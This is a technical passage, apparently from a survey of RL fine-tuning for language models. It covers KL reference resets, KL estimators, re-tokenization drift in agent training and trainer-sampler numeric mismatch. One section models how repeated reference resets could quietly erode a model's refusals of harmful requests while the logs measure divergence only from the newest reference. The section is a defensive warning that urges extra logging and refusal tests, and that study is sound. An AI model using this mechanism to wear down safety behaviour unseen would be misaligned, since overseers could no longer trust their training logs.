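If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the first logged loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Any other value points to a wrong reference, a different template or active dropout.

Preference data written by other models can cause a separate problem, even though the loss still starts at 0.693. Suppose the reference writes long, formal answers 99.9 percent of the time, and the dataset contains only pairs of short, casual ones. DPO can fit every pair by changing the odds among casual answers, which make up 0.1 percent of what the model writes. The loss falls, but the effect on the formal answers depends on how the change generalises. The link between DPO and the optimum $\pi^*$ holds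 only if the data cover the answers that the reference would give.

### When the reference is too old or too new

During a long training run, a policy that keeps improving moves away from a fixed reference, and the KL penalty grows. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, describe this in a run at NVIDIA that took about 16,000 GPU-hours. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, they write, the KL term could dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changed.

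Their remedy was a "hard reset", which copies a recent policy into the reference and clears the optimiser's stored state (its running averages of past gradients). When they extended the first stage of training without a reset, the score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset with the same settings, validation scores kept rising. Later stages combined resets with other changes, including new data, a penalty for answers that didn't end properly, more rollouts per prompt and a longer context window.

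The run shows that a hard reset can revive training, but not that the reference caused the trouble, because NVIDIA's team always reset the optimiser at the same time. They also used a $\beta$ of only 0.0001. By the formula above, a reward gap of 1 would then multiply the odds by $e^{10{,}000}$, so the penalty should hardly have limited where the policy ended up. It may still have mattered during sudden spikes in the divergence, which the team also saw. A run that reset only the optimiser would have shown whether resetting the reference was necessary.

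A reference can also be too recent. Immediately after the reference is reset to the current policy, the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero, so a program that resets before every update has no penalty. If it resets once per batch, the reference is the same snapshot as the old policy in the PPO ratio, and clipping already limits how far the policy moves from that snapshot.

Frequent resets of the reference limit how fast the policy changes, but it can still drift any distance from the SFT model if it does so slowly. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) refresh the reference at fixed intervals so that the policy shortens its answers gradually. Their reward for a correct answer shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, and they warn that a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

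### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If resets only weakened the penalty, a developer could get the same effect by lowering $\beta$ and keeping the reference fixed. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries in their 2026 paper on gradient regularisation. A gold reward model labelled the training pairs, and the table gives the percentage of summaries that it later rated above the dataset's reference summaries.

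| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points in three of the four settings. The researchers tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. For Pythia 1B, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference, and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets every 200 steps.

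With a fixed reference, no value of $\beta$ matched the resets. One comparison used $\beta = 0.06$ with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.3$ with resets, values chosen to give the two runs a similar optimum after about five rounds. At that point, the reward model being optimised gave both policies roughly the same score, as the formula predicts, but the gold model scored the policy with resets much higher.

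Ackermann and colleagues also kept the original reference and lowered the penalty each round, to $\beta/2$ in the second, $\beta/3$ in the third and so on. Each round then has the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule clearly beat a constant $\beta$ but did worse than resetting the reference.

The formula therefore gives the correct final policy but not the policies that training passes through on the way, which matter when the reward model is accurate only on some outputs. After a reset, the penalty keeps the policy near the previous round's result, whereas with a declining $\beta$ it still pulls the policy towards the SFT model. In a Pythia 1B run, the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers fell late in each round, after the reward had levelled off. Longer rounds also gave better results, though 400 steps per round took too much compute. These results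 suggest that resetting as soon as the reward levels off would be too early, at least with a learned reward.

Resets gave no consistent benefit on chat instructions. The researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With resets, the policy won 22.3, 27.1 and 42.4 percent of comparisons, against 25.1, 27.6 and 38.5 percent with a fixed reference. A three-billion-parameter model won 49.2 percent with resets and 52.8 percent without. This larger model trained for only 500 steps, enough for two resets at the usual interval.

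DPO gained little or nothing from resets even on summaries. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because DPO has no separate reward model with steep errors to avoid. The SFT model wrote the preference pairs, so they stop being samples from the reference policy after the first reset, which may also play a part.

### Moving-average references

A moving average replaces occasional jumps with a reference that follows the policy all the time. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update the reference's weights as

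$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta$$

If the policy moves at a steady pace, the reference settles $1/(1-\eta)$ of its own updates behind the policy. The paper's preferred setting was $\eta=0.99$ with one update every 10 training steps, which gives a lag of about 1,000 steps.

The penalty pulls the policy back across that gap, and if it pulls too hard the policy overshoots. Zhang and Ba show that the gap shrinks at each update only if

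$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to the change in its weights that affects them most. Between $\eta$ and $1+\eta$ the policy oscillates around the reference before settling, and above $1+\eta$ the oscillations grow. A fixed reference corresponds to $\eta=1$ and a limit of 2, so a moving average with $\eta=0.99$, which has a limit of 1.99, is barely less stable. The derivation assumes that gradients change slowly.

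In their main test, a three-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions with a search engine. Its average accuracy over seven datasets was 31.2 percent with ordinary GRPO and 34.8 percent with the moving average as the reference. Accuracy reached 42.3 percent when they also changed how the trainer computes the penalty, so that change helped more than the choice of reference in this test. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 52.8 percent with their method and 50.3 percent with GRPO.

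### What resets could do to refusals

Resets and moving averages have a drawback that these benchmarks don't measure. With a fixed reference, the penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards its fine-tuned behaviour. After a reset, the penalty pulls the policy towards its behaviour at the time of the reset, so it no longer helps restore any fine-tuned behaviour the policy had already lost by accident.

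The formula shows how a small reward difference can add up over several rounds. Suppose the SFT model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, the reward model scores compliance 0.5 higher than refusal, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The first round divides the odds of a refusal by $e$, which lowers the refusal rate to 97.3 percent, and it would stay there with a fixed reference. If the reference is reset after each round, every round divides the odds by $e$ again, and the refusal rate falls to 83 percent after three rounds and 40 percent after five.

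The log may not show the change, because the trainer measures divergence from the newest reference. In the two-answer example, the divergence at the end of the second round is 0.07 from the reset reference but 0.60 from the original model. A team that uses resets should also log the divergence from the SFT checkpoint and repeat its refusal tests after each reset.

Neither *Scaling Up RL* nor Ackermann and colleagues tested refusals, so these figures only illustrate a mechanism. The size of the loss would depend on whether the grader favours compliance. If it favours neither compliance nor refusal, the optimum stays the same from round to round, and only accidental changes can accumulate.

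### Why the same estimate can work or do nothing

An exact KL divergence between whole answers would require the probability of every possible answer. Trainers instead estimate it from the tokens that the policy sampled. With $w_t$ for the probability of a token under the reference divided by its probability under the policy, the two most common estimates are

$$\text{K1}_t=-\log w_t,\qquad \text{K3}_t=w_t-1-\log w_t$$

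K1 can be negative for a single token, whereas K3 can't, and K3 usually varies less. Averaged over the policy's own samples, both give the correct divergence. That doesn't guarantee a correct update, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain. The gradient of the average has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[K]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta K\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[K\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

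The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts. The first comes from the change in the KL estimate for a given answer, and the second from the change in how often the policy writes that answer. A trainer that adds the estimate to the loss computes only the first part, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step, while one that subtracts it from the reward computes only the second.

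For K1, the first part is zero. The reference is frozen, so the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$, and its average is

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

K1 therefore gives the full gradient of the KL penalty when it is used in the reward. When it is used in the loss, the reference policy drops out of the gradient, so K1 has no regularising effect and only adds noise to the updates.

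For K3, neither the loss term nor the reward term alone gives the correct gradient. In the loss, K3 gives the token-level gradient of the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, instead of from the policy to the reference. This also pulls the policy back toward the reference, but with a different strength. In the reward, K3 gives the correct gradient minus the loss term's gradient, and the result can point in the wrong direction.

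The table shows this for a policy that gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.8, while the reference gives it 0.5. The middle column is the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the better answer, before multiplying by $\beta$. The last column summarises what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and placement | Pull on the policy | Training |
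|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.22 towards the reference (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | 0.30 towards the reference | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.08 away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |

In the last row, the policy already produces the worse answer less often than the reference does. The K3 penalty is 0.58 for the worse answer and 0.10 for the better one, so the update makes the worse answer even less likely.

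Putting the K1 estimate in the loss causes no error and the logged divergence is correct, but the divergence rises as if there were no penalty. In some libraries, one setting chooses the estimate and another chooses whether it goes in the reward or the loss, so a developer can pick K1 correctly and still train without regularisation. A short trial with a much larger $\beta$ would expose this, because a working penalty should keep the divergence clearly lower.

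### Disagreements about the best placement

Shah and colleagues recommend putting the K1 estimate in the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.05, this beat K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16 and 4 percent for Llama. Using either estimate in both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, and did better than using K3 in the loss alone.

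Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that a penalty inside the reward conflicts with GRPO's normalisation. Suppose four answers are all correct, and their penalties are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. Without the penalties, every advantage would be zero. Subtracting them gives rewards of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, and the last answer gets an advantage of −1.73 under their definition of the standard deviation, or −1.5 with the sample standard deviation. Halving the penalty coefficient $\beta$ would not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

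The two results are compatible because Shah and colleagues trained with methods that subtract the group's average but don't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, Yao and colleagues compute the advantage from the reward alone, then subtract $\beta$ times the sum of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ over the current token and all later ones. The later tokens belong in the sum because an early token changes which continuations the policy generates, an effect that K3 in the loss leaves out.

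Zhang and Ba argue for leaving it out. They think that in a long chain of reasoning, penalising an early token for the divergence of all later tokens adds little useful information, so they penalise each token only for its own divergence. As evidence they cite WARP, an earlier method with a moving-average reference and a penalty on whole answers, which reached 10.6 percent on the search tasks, compared with 31.2 percent for GRPO. The gap is large, but comparing two complete methods doesn't show that the penalty alone caused it.

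They also repair the estimates for use in the loss by multiplying them by a factor that always equals 1 but has a non-zero gradient. Both K1 and K3 then give the correct gradient for each token's own divergence. Their best results came from computing the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens at each position and estimating the rest from one sampled token. With this method, the direction that K3 follows in the loss scored 42.3 percent and the usual direction 36.4 percent, although the usual direction caught up when they added a term that encourages variety. K3's reversed direction is therefore not necessarily a defect, even though it optimises a different objective from the one in the formula.

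### Whether to keep the penalty

Several developers have dropped the KL penalty when training with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, and Kimi K2 as a model whose developers kept it. The argument for dropping it is that a rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the SFT model, so the penalty only limits what the policy can learn. Dropping it also saves the memory and computing time that the reference model needs. Experiments by Shah and colleagues partly support dropping the penalty. A weaker penalty gave better results in their mathematics runs, and removing it worked best when they trained a model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs.

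The argument for keeping the KL penalty with such rewards is that it stabilises training. *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty suits base models, which have to change a lot, better than a checkpoint that already reasons well. In its tests, a small penalty helped stop the policy from narrowing to a few kinds of answer, but so did a looser clipping limit and a bonus for variety. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss steadied training on rollouts from out-of-date weights where it was unstable without a penalty.

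With a learned reward, the penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to text that the grader can score reliably. In the GSM8K runs with a judge model, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed without a KL penalty. Gradient regularisation worked even better in those runs, but training against a reward model or a judge without any protection is hard to justify.

For rule-based rewards, a small KL penalty or none is reasonable if the developers watch for instability, though they lose some protection for behaviour that the rule doesn't score, such as refusals and tone. They can keep the SFT checkpoint and periodically measure the policy's divergence from it on a fixed set of prompts that includes harmful requests. This takes much less compute than scoring every rollout.

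## Trainer and sampler disagreeing about which tokens were produced

Every log-probability in the PPO ratio and the KL penalty refers to a particular token, so the trainer needs the exact tokens that the sampler drew. When a rollout is a single answer, the inference engine can pass these tokens on directly. Agents make this harder because a separate program, the harness, runs the tools and builds each new prompt. Most harnesses exchange messages with the model as text, which doesn't preserve the original token boundaries.

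### Why encoding doesn't undo decoding

A tokenizer always splits the same string in the same way. Decoding joins the tokens' text, so several different splits can produce the same string, and the model may sample one that the tokenizer would not choose. In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a model writes "having" as "h" and "aving". When the harness sends the conversation back for the next turn, the tokenizer splits the word into "hav" and "ing".

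A trainer that keeps only the text would then train on the wrong tokens. Suppose the policy gave "h" a probability of 0.02 at that position and "hav" a probability of 0.0001 (both invented). If the answer has a positive advantage, the update makes "hav" more likely, although the policy never sampled it. The trainer also scores every later token in a slightly different context from the one used in sampling.

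Whether the logs show this depends on where the old policy's log-probabilities come from. On the first update step, the ratio should be 1. If the log-probabilities come from the sampler, the ratio at "hav" is instead 0.0001/0.02, or 0.005. If the trainer recomputes them from the re-encoded text, the numerator and denominator are both the probability of "hav", so the ratio is exactly 1 and the mismatch is hidden. A change in the number of tokens is easier to catch. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind*, which describes the training framework Miles, "Hel" and "lo" are re-encoded as the single token "Hello". The trainer then has one token fewer than the sampler has log-probabilities, which can stop the program with an error.

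### Three causes in agent training

Write $p_i$ for the prompt tokens of the agent's call number $i$ and $a_i$ for the tokens the model sampled in reply. A trainer can join two calls into one sequence without changing anything only if the next prompt begins with exactly those tokens:

$$(p_i,a_i)\preceq p_{i+1}$$

*Agent Lightning v1.0* identifies three causes that break this condition: chat templates, re-encoding and tool-call parsers.

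A chat template may render a whole conversation differently than it would if each message were rendered separately and the results joined. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any reasoning that the model wrote before the last user message. According to LMSYS, the Terminus-2 harness sends terminal output back as user messages, so each new output causes the template to delete reasoning from earlier turns. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) tested 19 model families to see whether adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. All but Qwen3 passed, and a one-line change to its template fixed the problem. The test covers only tool messages, so a template can pass it and still delete reasoning when a user message arrives.

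Re-encoding changes the tokens even when the text stays the same, as with "having".

Tool-call parsers turn the model's output into a structured object, which the template later writes out as text again. If the model wrote compact JSON, the template may add a space after every comma and colon. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a 2025 post by the Agent Lightning team, warns that some parsers also repair invalid JSON. The trainer then receives a correct call in place of the model's mistake, so training can't discourage the mistake.

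Templates and parsers usually change the text as well as the tokens. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, built small test cases of both. Reapplying the template preserved the text in two of six cases, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. A string comparison like Poolside's can therefore catch most of these changes.

### Comparing the remedies

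| Remedy | What the trainer receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Carry token IDs throughout | One sequence per rollout | Needs access to the sampler's tokens and a history that the harness doesn't edit |
| Replace re-encoded segments with stored IDs | One sequence per rollout | Off-policy if the sampler read the re-encoded version |
| Merge calls only when the prefix matches exactly | One or more sequences per rollout | The number of sequences varies |
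| Train each call separately | One sequence per call | Processes the shared context again for every call |

Token-in, token-out designs carry token IDs throughout. Hugging Face reduces them to one rule, never to re-encode decoded tokens. The program keeps the sampled tokens in a buffer and decodes a copy only to find out which tool to run. To add a tool result, it renders a dummy conversation with and without that result and appends the difference to the buffer. The inference engine must return token IDs, which vLLM's standard chat interface has been able to do since version 0.10.2.

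Miles may need to make small repairs where turns join. Qwen3 stops at its end-of-turn marker, but its template puts a line break after the marker, so Miles adds the missing line break. GLM-4.7 ends a turn by sampling the marker that opens the next message. If the harness then inserts a different kind of message, Miles overwrites the marker and excludes that position from the loss.

Some harnesses send back a slightly altered history, so the program also has to decide whether the altered version still matches the stored one. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a setting that compares only each message's role and visible text. A message that calls a tool often has no visible text, so two calls to different tools can count as the same message. The trainer may then silently keep a history containing a call that the agent never made.

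Long-running harnesses also replace old turns with a summary. Hugging Face's workaround treats everything up to the last such edit as prompt, which can leave only a few hundred trainable tokens out of tens of thousands. A trainer can keep every sampled token by using each call as a separate sequence, since each call still has a definite prompt and reply. Hugging Face argues that the training objective is undefined across an edited history, but this is only true if the calls are joined into a single sequence.

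Training on every call separately is always correct but takes a lot of compute. LMSYS puts a typical software task at 30 to 50 turns. If each of 40 turns adds the same number of tokens, separate training processes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 turns' worth of text instead of 40, about 20 times as much. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one problem can produce hundreds of separate sequences with complex coding harnesses. A trainer can avoid the repetition by arranging the calls as a tree and processing each shared prefix once, but this requires custom attention code and substantial changes to the training software.

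*Agent Lightning v1.0* uses exact-prefix merging as a compromise. A mismatch then causes some repeated computation but doesn't change what the trainer learns from each call.

### How replacement can make training off-policy

Putting the stored tokens back seems harmless, because they are the ones the model wrote. The difficulty is what the model read before its next reply. Let $\hat a_i$ be the re-encoded version of reply $a_i$, and let $\Delta_{i+1}$ be the new text, such as a tool result. The sampler read the first of these prompts, but the trainer uses the second:

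$$p_{i+1}=p_i\,\|\,\hat a_i\,\|\,\Delta_{i+1},\qquad \tilde p_{i+1}=p_i\,\|\,a_i\,\|\,\Delta_{i+1}$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining. In the example, the model wrote its second reply after reading "hav" and "ing", but the trainer computes that reply's probability after "h" and "aving". Replacement corrects the first reply's tokens but puts the second reply after tokens the model did not read when writing it. So the trainer's probabilities for the second reply can differ from the sampler's even with identical weights.

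Whether this happens depends on the order of operations. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym software, describes a fix that puts the stored tokens into the new prompt before the model generates, so the sampler and the trainer both use "h" and "aving".

An audit can miss the problem if it checks only the tokens that count towards the loss. *T1* reports an audit of 1,402 training samples in which all of those tokens matched the ones the sampler drew. But when a later prompt contains a re-encoded reply, *T1*'s program puts the original reply into the training sequence instead. The trained tokens are still correct, but those after the replacement follow a different context from the one the sampler used.

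### How far re-encoding moves one update

Dong and Qin measured how sensitive an update is to the choice of tokens. For each batch of eight rollouts, they computed two updates from the same checkpoint, one using the tokens as sampled and the other using the same text with some tokens split in two, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The rewards and advantages were identical. For scale, they computed a third update from a different batch of rollouts on the same task.

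Write $\Delta W$ for the change that an update makes to the trained weights. The distance between two updates, relative to their average size, is

$$c(1,2)=\frac{\|\Delta W_1-\Delta W_2\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\Delta W_1\|+\|\Delta W_2\|\big)}$$

and the main result is a ratio of average distances:

$$R=\frac{\text{mean of } c(\text{sampled},\ \text{split})}{\text{mean of } c(\text{sampled},\ \text{other batch})}$$

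If $R$ is 1, splitting the tokens moves the update as far as replacing the whole batch does. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B learning to add three-digit numbers. The last column shows how much the displacements from different batches point the same way, where 0 means no shared direction and 1 means identical displacements.

| Tokens split | Share of tokens | $R$ | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
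| One per rollout, at random | 4% | 0.556 | 0.037 |
| One per rollout, the earliest possible | 4% | 0.715 | 0.160 |
| One per rollout, the latest possible | 4% | 0.433 | 0.026 |
| Random | 3% | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| Random | 10% | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| Random | 33% | 0.945 | 0.145 |

Splitting about one token in 25 at random therefore moved the update a little over half as far as using different data did. $R$ rose with the share of split tokens in all four models tested, which had up to eight billion parameters. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Training every weight instead lowered the average $R$ from 0.764 to 0.511. The effect also remained under five versions of the training objective and when Dong and Qin compared raw gradients without an optimiser.

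The ratio is less alarming than it can sound, because swapping one small batch for another already changes the update a lot. That change shrinks as batches grow, though, while the shared part of the splitting effect doesn't. Dong and Qin predict that $R$ for one random split would double at about 650 rollouts per batch, but they didn't test this.

The shared direction matters because unrelated errors tend to cancel over many batches. For comparison, displacements caused by changing the batch had a value of about 0.01. If $d$ is the typical size of a displacement and $\rho$ is the value in the last column, the sum of $N$ displacements has a squared length of

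$$N d^2\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)$$

With $\rho=0.160$, the shared part outweighs the rest after about seven batches. This calculation applies to batches at one checkpoint. Dong and Qin found a shared direction at later checkpoints too, but didn't measure whether it was the same one, so they can't say how much the effect accumulates over a run.

They also asked whether a trainer could correct the update by reweighting its tokens, and proved that in a simple model it can't. Take the four strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and suppose the policy samples "ab". If each string is one token, the update changes the relative odds of "ba" and "bb":

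$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}=\lambda\big(\pi(bb)-\pi(ba)\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the step. If each character is its own token, sampling "ab" never involves the choice that follows "b", so those odds stay the same. Unless "ba" and "bb" are equally likely, the two ways of splitting agree only when the step is zero. This supports the claim in vLLM's post that token-level importance weights can't correct the drift. The proof assumes separate probability tables for the two ways of splitting, but a real network shares its weights between them.

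### How often tokens change in practice

Dong and Qin measured how often re-encoding changes the tokens without deliberate splitting. They sampled 2,048 answers from each of the four models in each of three settings, decoded and re-encoded every answer, and compared the tokens. Re-encoding changed the tokens most often for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 4.1 percent of its answers to GSM8K questions without a chat template and 5.2 percent with one. In every other case, it changed at most 0.4 percent of answers.

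Even the affected answers differed in only 2.6 tokens on average. Across all settings, re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of tokens, so the smallest share in the splitting experiments, 3 percent, was nearly 40 times higher. Re-encoding also mostly merged tokens instead of splitting them. Of 274 differing stretches of text, 201 had fewer tokens after re-encoding and only eight had more. The experiments therefore show how an update responds to far more splitting than ordinary re-encoding causes.

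The answers in this audit had at most 200 tokens, and agents write far more. At the highest rate found, re-encoding would change about eight tokens in a rollout with 10,000 sampled tokens. It can therefore break the match between turns in many long rollouts while changing very few of their tokens.

### Whether the trained model gets worse

Dong and Qin then trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. Both models in a pair used the same fixed set of rollouts, but one had a tenth of its tokens split. The model trained on the original tokens ended up more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference in average accuracy.

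Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gives a firmer answer. It excluded pairs in which the model trained on the original tokens ended below 10 percent accuracy. This removed two pairs and raised the average lead to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But the rule depends on the accuracy of only one model in each pair, and both excluded pairs favoured the split tokens, so Dong and Qin were right to emphasise the result for all 18. In separate control runs, changing only the order of the training batches produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

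These results make some common warnings look too strong, such as Hugging Face's statement that re-encoding makes the gradient signal "completely unreliable". Splitting 10% of the tokens, more than 100 times the highest rate in the audit, did not clearly reduce average accuracy. However, the experiment used only one small model and never sampled new rollouts during training.

The best evidence for serious harm comes from *AT$^2$PO* (2026), a paper on training search agents. It describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier method with Qwen3 models, in which several runs collapsed early. The program decoded each reply, added the search results as text and re-encoded the whole conversation. Training was stable when the program kept the original token IDs instead.

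That comparison shows that the new token handling helped, but not that re-encoded words caused the collapse. The paper doesn't report how many tokens changed. A single merged token could have shifted the loss mask or the stored log-probabilities for the rest of a rollout, which would do much more damage than the merge itself. Changed tokens may also have become more common during training. Counting the changed tokens in the failed runs would help separate these explanations.

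Other support is less specific. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, calls token-in, token-out "critical for asynchronous RL training". In *T1*, the average gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities was 0.013 with its token handling and 0.021 without. The run with token handling also used a correction for numerical differences, so the comparison doesn't show how much the token handling contributed. Keeping token IDs is still the sensible default, because it adds little overhead where the engine returns them and prevents the larger changes that templates and parsers make, which Dong and Qin's training experiment didn't cover.

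### One rollout counted several times

Exact-prefix merging avoids training on the wrong tokens, but it can turn one rollout into several training samples. A harness also creates extra samples when it summarises its history or starts a second agent. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*'s coding runs, only 36 percent of rollouts remained a single sample, and the average was 2.4 samples per rollout. These figures don't separate re-encoding from the other causes.

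When a rollout is split into several samples, each sample normally gets the whole rollout's reward, which can distort GRPO's group average. Suppose one rollout earns a reward of 1 and is split into three samples, while another earns 0 and stays whole. The average reward is 1/2 over rollouts but (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4 over samples.

| What the trainer counts | Group average | Advantage of each successful sample | Advantage of the failed sample |
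|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 1/2 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Samples | 3/4 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

If the failed rollout had split into three instead, the average would be 1/4, and the successful sample would have an advantage of 1.5. The answers and rewards are the same in both cases, but accidents of tokenization change how strongly the update rewards success or penalises failure. *Agent Lightning v1.0* therefore recommends computing advantages per rollout. It reports that verl Uni-Agent and Polar already do this, while two other training frameworks, slime and AReaL, compute them per sample.

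The loss needs a similar correction. In another of its examples, rollout A has two samples of 50 and 100 tokens, rollout B has three samples of 30 tokens each, and rollout C has one sample of 40 tokens. The table shows each rollout's weight under three ways of averaging the loss.

| Averaging method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Within each sample, then over samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
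| Within each rollout, then over rollouts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging over samples gives B half the total weight, instead of the quarter it would have had if it had stayed whole. Averaging over all tokens avoids this, but *Agent Lightning v1.0* found that it could make training unstable when a batch contained many long failed answers, so it prefers to average within each rollout first.

In its test on a nine-billion-parameter coding model, per-sample advantages with token averaging gave a validation score of 35.0 percent. Correcting only the advantages gave 33.1 percent, and correcting the loss as well gave 38.2 percent. With about 400 held-out tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the differences could be partly due to chance. The arithmetic supports counting rollouts more strongly than this test does.

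To count rollouts correctly, the trainer has to keep a rollout identifier and a group identifier with every sample. It should also put all samples from one rollout into the same update, since otherwise it would evaluate parts of the rollout under different versions of the policy. When a harness retries a call after a lost connection, the log can contain two replies to the same prompt. *Agent Lightning v1.0* keeps only the latest.

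## Trainer and sampler assigning different probabilities to the same tokens

Even with identical weights, the trainer and the sampler can compute different probabilities for the same token IDs. The inference engine and the training software implement the same mathematical function but round intermediate results differently. This makes the rollouts slightly off-policy from the first step.

### Where the difference comes from

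Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, can't represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which makes the errors much smaller, but a language model performs billions of additions and passes the results through dozens of layers.

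The two engines add numbers in different orders partly because they use different kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out each operation. The sampler also handles one new token at a time, while the trainer processes a whole answer at once. Even a single engine can give different results for the same text, because a kernel may divide its work differently when the batch size changes. *ScaleRLT* (2026) reports that a trainer reproduced the sampler's log-probabilities exactly in all 167 test cases when it copied the sampler's batches, order of steps and kernel. If the sampler had generated an answer in a batch, processing that answer alone never gave an exact match.

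Some developers also store the sampler's weights in 8-bit formats such as FP8 to generate text faster, which makes the gap larger.

Mixture-of-experts models add another source of error. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. When two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change which expert is chosen. In an example from *Miles v0.1*, the sampler uses experts 2 and 7 for a token, but the trainer picks 2 and 8. The update then changes expert 8, which did not help produce the token, instead of expert 7.

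Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens in a Qwen1.5 model with 24 such layers. On average, the two engines chose different experts in 3.69 layers per token, and they agreed in every layer for only 8 percent of tokens. The log-odds of the sampled token differed by more than 1 for 1.13 percent of tokens, compared with 0.028 percent in a dense model, which has no experts. (A difference of 1 would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.73.)

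Large gaps were more common where the engines chose different experts in more layers. But even where they chose the same experts in all 24 layers, their outputs differed about three times as much as in the dense model. Different expert choices for earlier tokens may explain this, but the paper didn't test that.

### How small gaps add up

The gap at one token is the difference between the two log-probabilities, both computed with the weights that generated the answer:

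$$\delta_t=\log\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Over a whole answer the gaps add, so the probabilities differ by a factor of

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{samp}}_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big)$$

If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.49, $\delta_t$ is about −0.02. If every token in a 1,000-token answer had this gap, the answer would be about 600 million times less likely under the trainer than under the sampler. If the gaps had the same size but random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the answer's two probabilities would typically differ by a factor of about 1.9.

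In practice, the gaps don't cancel completely. The sampler tends to draw tokens whose probabilities its rounding errors have raised, so the average gap over its draws is never positive and equals minus the KL divergence of the sampler from the trainer. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured a gap of about 0.02 per token with an FP8 sampler. In long answers it added up to 8.9, a factor of about 7,000. They also found that a large factor doesn't necessarily make the update wrong, because the error matters only if it is related to the gradient.

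### The VeXact experiments

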